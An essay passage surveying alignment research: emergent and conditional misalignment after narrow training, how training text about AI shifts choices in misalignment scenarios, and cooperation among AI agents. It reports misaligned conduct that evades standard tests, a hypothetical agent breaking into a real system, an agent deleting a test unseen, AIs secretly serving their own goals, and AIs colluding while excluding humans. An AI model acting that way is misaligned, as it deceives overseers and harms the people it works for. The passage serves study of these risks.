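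Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared retrained models with their pretrained versions. The two versions usually differed in the average and spread of their alignment scores, which counts against the idea that retraining simply returns a model to its pretrained behaviour. But the two sets of scores showed some signs of correlation. The researchers could also predict how well aligned a model's answers to particular questions would be after the narrow training from its internal activity beforehand. Earlier dispositions seem to affect where the bad behaviour appears but don't fully explain it.

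These experiments give some support to each side of the debate. The spread of misalignment suggests that models connect many norms with one another, as "emergent alignment" would require. But few people who took a job giving reckless financial advice would become hostile about everything else, so a model's good conduct seems easier to dislodge than a person's. Retraining didn't remove it entirely, though, since about 59% of Llama's answers still didn't count as misaligned.

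Adding good examples to training may hide misalignment instead of removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on mixtures of insecure code and examples of helpful, harmless and honest conduct. DeepSeek-V3.1 looked aligned on the standard questions whatever the proportion of insecure code. But when its instructions mentioned coding, it gave more misaligned answers, and the rate rose with the share of insecure code. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern. A developer who asked only the standard questions would have concluded that these models had kept their norms.

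### What models read about AI

Human text also contains a great deal about AI, much of it about machines that deceive people or turn on their makers. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether training on such text makes models behave worse. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers and trained on about 550 billion tokens, or word fragments. The models differed only in what their training text said about AI. The researchers removed most discussion of AI from one model's text, along with unflattering accounts of fictional machines such as HAL 9000. They added about 1% of invented documents to the text for two others, showing AIs behaving either badly or well when a lot was at stake.

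The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| What the model read about AI | Scenarios like those in the invented documents | Scenarios with no matching documents |
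|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The last column is more informative. For each scenario in the middle column, the researchers had generated an average of about 2,800 documents in which an AI facing something similar made the right choice, so the model may have memorized the answer. They generated no such documents for the scenarios in the last column, and the model still did very well on them. Adding stories of good AIs also helped more than removing the existing discussion did.

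Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training. When also instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on stories of good AIs. Strangely, the model trained on extra stories of bad AIs now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that a model may be easier to train out of bad behaviour if it has been exposed to more of it.

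The discussion of AI that worried the researchers includes technical writing on AI safety as well as science fiction. Early warnings that AI would be unkind may therefore have made later models slightly less kind, although this experiment can't separate their effect from that of science fiction.

The results support Millidge's view that prediction can give a model lasting moral tendencies. But a model gives up nothing by choosing between two written options, and Tice and colleagues describe their test as measuring how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave. Their post-training used example conversations and comparisons between answers, without long practice at tasks that reward cheating, so the experiment doesn't test the situation that worries Byrnes most.

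### Conduct in real work

An agent's actions on a real computer can be hard to interpret. Suppose a developer tests an agent's hacking ability and tells it that everything it sees is simulated, but the test computer has a live internet connection that nobody noticed. The agent then breaks into a real company's system despite clear signs that the company exists.

Someone who breaks a window because her employer told her the burglary was a drill hasn't shown that she approves of burglary. But if she ignores the frightened family inside, she isn't taking the norm against burglary very seriously. It would be mildly reassuring if the AI agent didn't try to conceal its break-in, though an agent that believes its target is imaginary has little reason to hide.

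Everyday experience provides some evidence that models behave well, because people use agents for real work. The interviewer in *interview with steven byrnes on his mainline takeoff* contacted Byrnes after noticing how capable Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become while remaining friendly and willing to accept correction. But users see only what an agent shows them, and may not notice if it has deleted a test.

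### Norms without sanctions

Human norms depend on more than conscience. In a December 2025 talk, published as *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge argued that many human values developed because they sustain cooperation. He listed conditions under which this works, including repeated dealings, good memories, reputations and roughly equal power.

A simple game shows why these conditions matter. Two traders earn 3 points each from every honest deal. A trader who cheats an honest partner gets 5 points once, but after that neither trusts the other and each gets 1 point per deal. If there is a 90% chance of another deal after each one, a trader who stays honest can expect 3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 30 points. If she cheats on the first deal, she can expect 5 + 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 14. Honesty earns more than cheating as long as the chance of another deal is above 50%.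 If the chance is 20%, she can expect 3.75 points from honesty and 5.25 from cheating.

Now suppose one trader is so powerful that after cheating she can force her partner to accept terms that still give her 3 points per deal. Her partner remembers that she cheated but can't do anything about it, so cheating earns her 2 points more than honesty, however likely they are to meet again.

An AI could be in either position. If it starts each conversation with no memory of the last, or can return under another name, a bad reputation may not affect it much. If it becomes far more powerful than the people it deals with, they can't punish it. Developers can retrain or withdraw a model that misbehaves, which works somewhat like a sanction, but only if they find out and still can. But Millidge points out that AIs might have longer memories than people and be able to inspect one another's internal activity,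 which could let them detect cheating much better than we can.

That might make AIs extremely cooperative with one another without making them kind to us, just as people cooperate to run slaughterhouses without being kind to the animals. Commenters on the talk worried that an AI might leave humans out of the group it cooperates with, and Millidge accepts that cooperation doesn't have to involve humans.

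Another commenter distinguishes caring about friendship for its own sake from being friendly because it is useful. People can keep a useful habit for years, but they drop it quickly when circumstances change. As a child, the commenter learned to ask his parents to drive him places, and he stopped almost as soon as this was no longer useful. Millidge describes rules such as "thou shalt not steal" as summaries of what usually works, and suggests that a mind with enough computing power could calculate each case instead. The commenter doubts that this takes superhuman intelligence, since ordinary people make exceptions to their habits all the time.

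Byrnes uses a story about an all-powerful being to show why most people don't treat kindness this way. Every day, the being offers him something in return for harm to aliens too far away ever to affect him. Eventually it offers to buy his wife a small bubble tea if he presses a button that will destroy a planet of billions. Nobody would ever know, but he wouldn't press it, because the thought of their suffering is itself unpleasant. An AI penalized only when somebody catches it has no equivalent aversion to the suffering itself.

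This leaves the question of why people don't gradually learn that harming those who are far away has no consequences. Byrnes tentatively answers that the brain adjusts its sense of compassion mainly when other people are physically present. When they are absent, it keeps applying what it has learned but doesn't update it, so repeatedly getting away with harming absent friends doesn't teach most people to stop caring about them.

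One reader thought this was too flattering to humans. Some people would keep pressing the button, the reader argued, and many others behave well mainly because they depend on their neighbours and fear the police. Where those restraints are missing, as in colonial Africa, people have done terrible things. Byrnes agreed. He uses human kindness to show that such a motive is possible, and doesn't claim that everybody has enough of it.

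Sanctions alone can't make AIs follow norms either. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien*, Byrnes considers how a society would function if it had to treat everyone as a potential thief. A homeowner who installed an alarm would have to wonder whether the alarm company was planning to rob her, and anyone she hired to check would raise the same problem. Human institutions are practical because most people don't look for every chance to cheat. If AI agents did, people would have to monitor them much more closely than they monitor one another.

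The legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield argues for connecting AI to the institutions that maintain human norms. In *Alignment is social* (2025), she holds that static documents such as constitutions are not enough, because a society's norms depend on shared judgments that change, and that an AI should be able to recognise those judgments and adapt to them. This could keep an AI's knowledge of norms up to date and make breaches easier to identify, but the AI would still need some reason to comply when nobody could hold it responsible.

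### Cooperation among AI agents

Researchers have also put language models in groups to see whether they develop cooperative norms by themselves. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents play a game in which a donor could give points to a recipient, who received twice the amount given. Donors could see how recipients had treated others earlier, so generous agents could earn a good reputation. The most successful agents survived into the next generation, where newcomers could learn from their strategies.

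Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents scored much higher than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which scored higher than groups of GPT-4o agents. When agents could also give up points to punish others, the Claude groups did better still, but the other two didn't benefit. Results also varied between runs of the same model. The rules were the same for every group, so incentives alone don't explain the differences between models. What each model had learned beforehand evidently mattered, as did chance events early in a group's history.

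Cooperation can also collapse. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti and colleagues gave groups of agents a shared resource, such as the fish in a lake, that would run out if they took too much. Most models failed to preserve it, and even the best did so in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents did better when they could talk to each other, and when they were prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. The models could apparently apply this moral argument but often didn't unless prompted.

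All of these models are now old, and current ones may cooperate better. A more revealing experiment would let a group settle into a generous convention, then tell some members that their next choice would be secret and that the game would end right after it. Agents that had been generous only because it benefited them should then keep their points.
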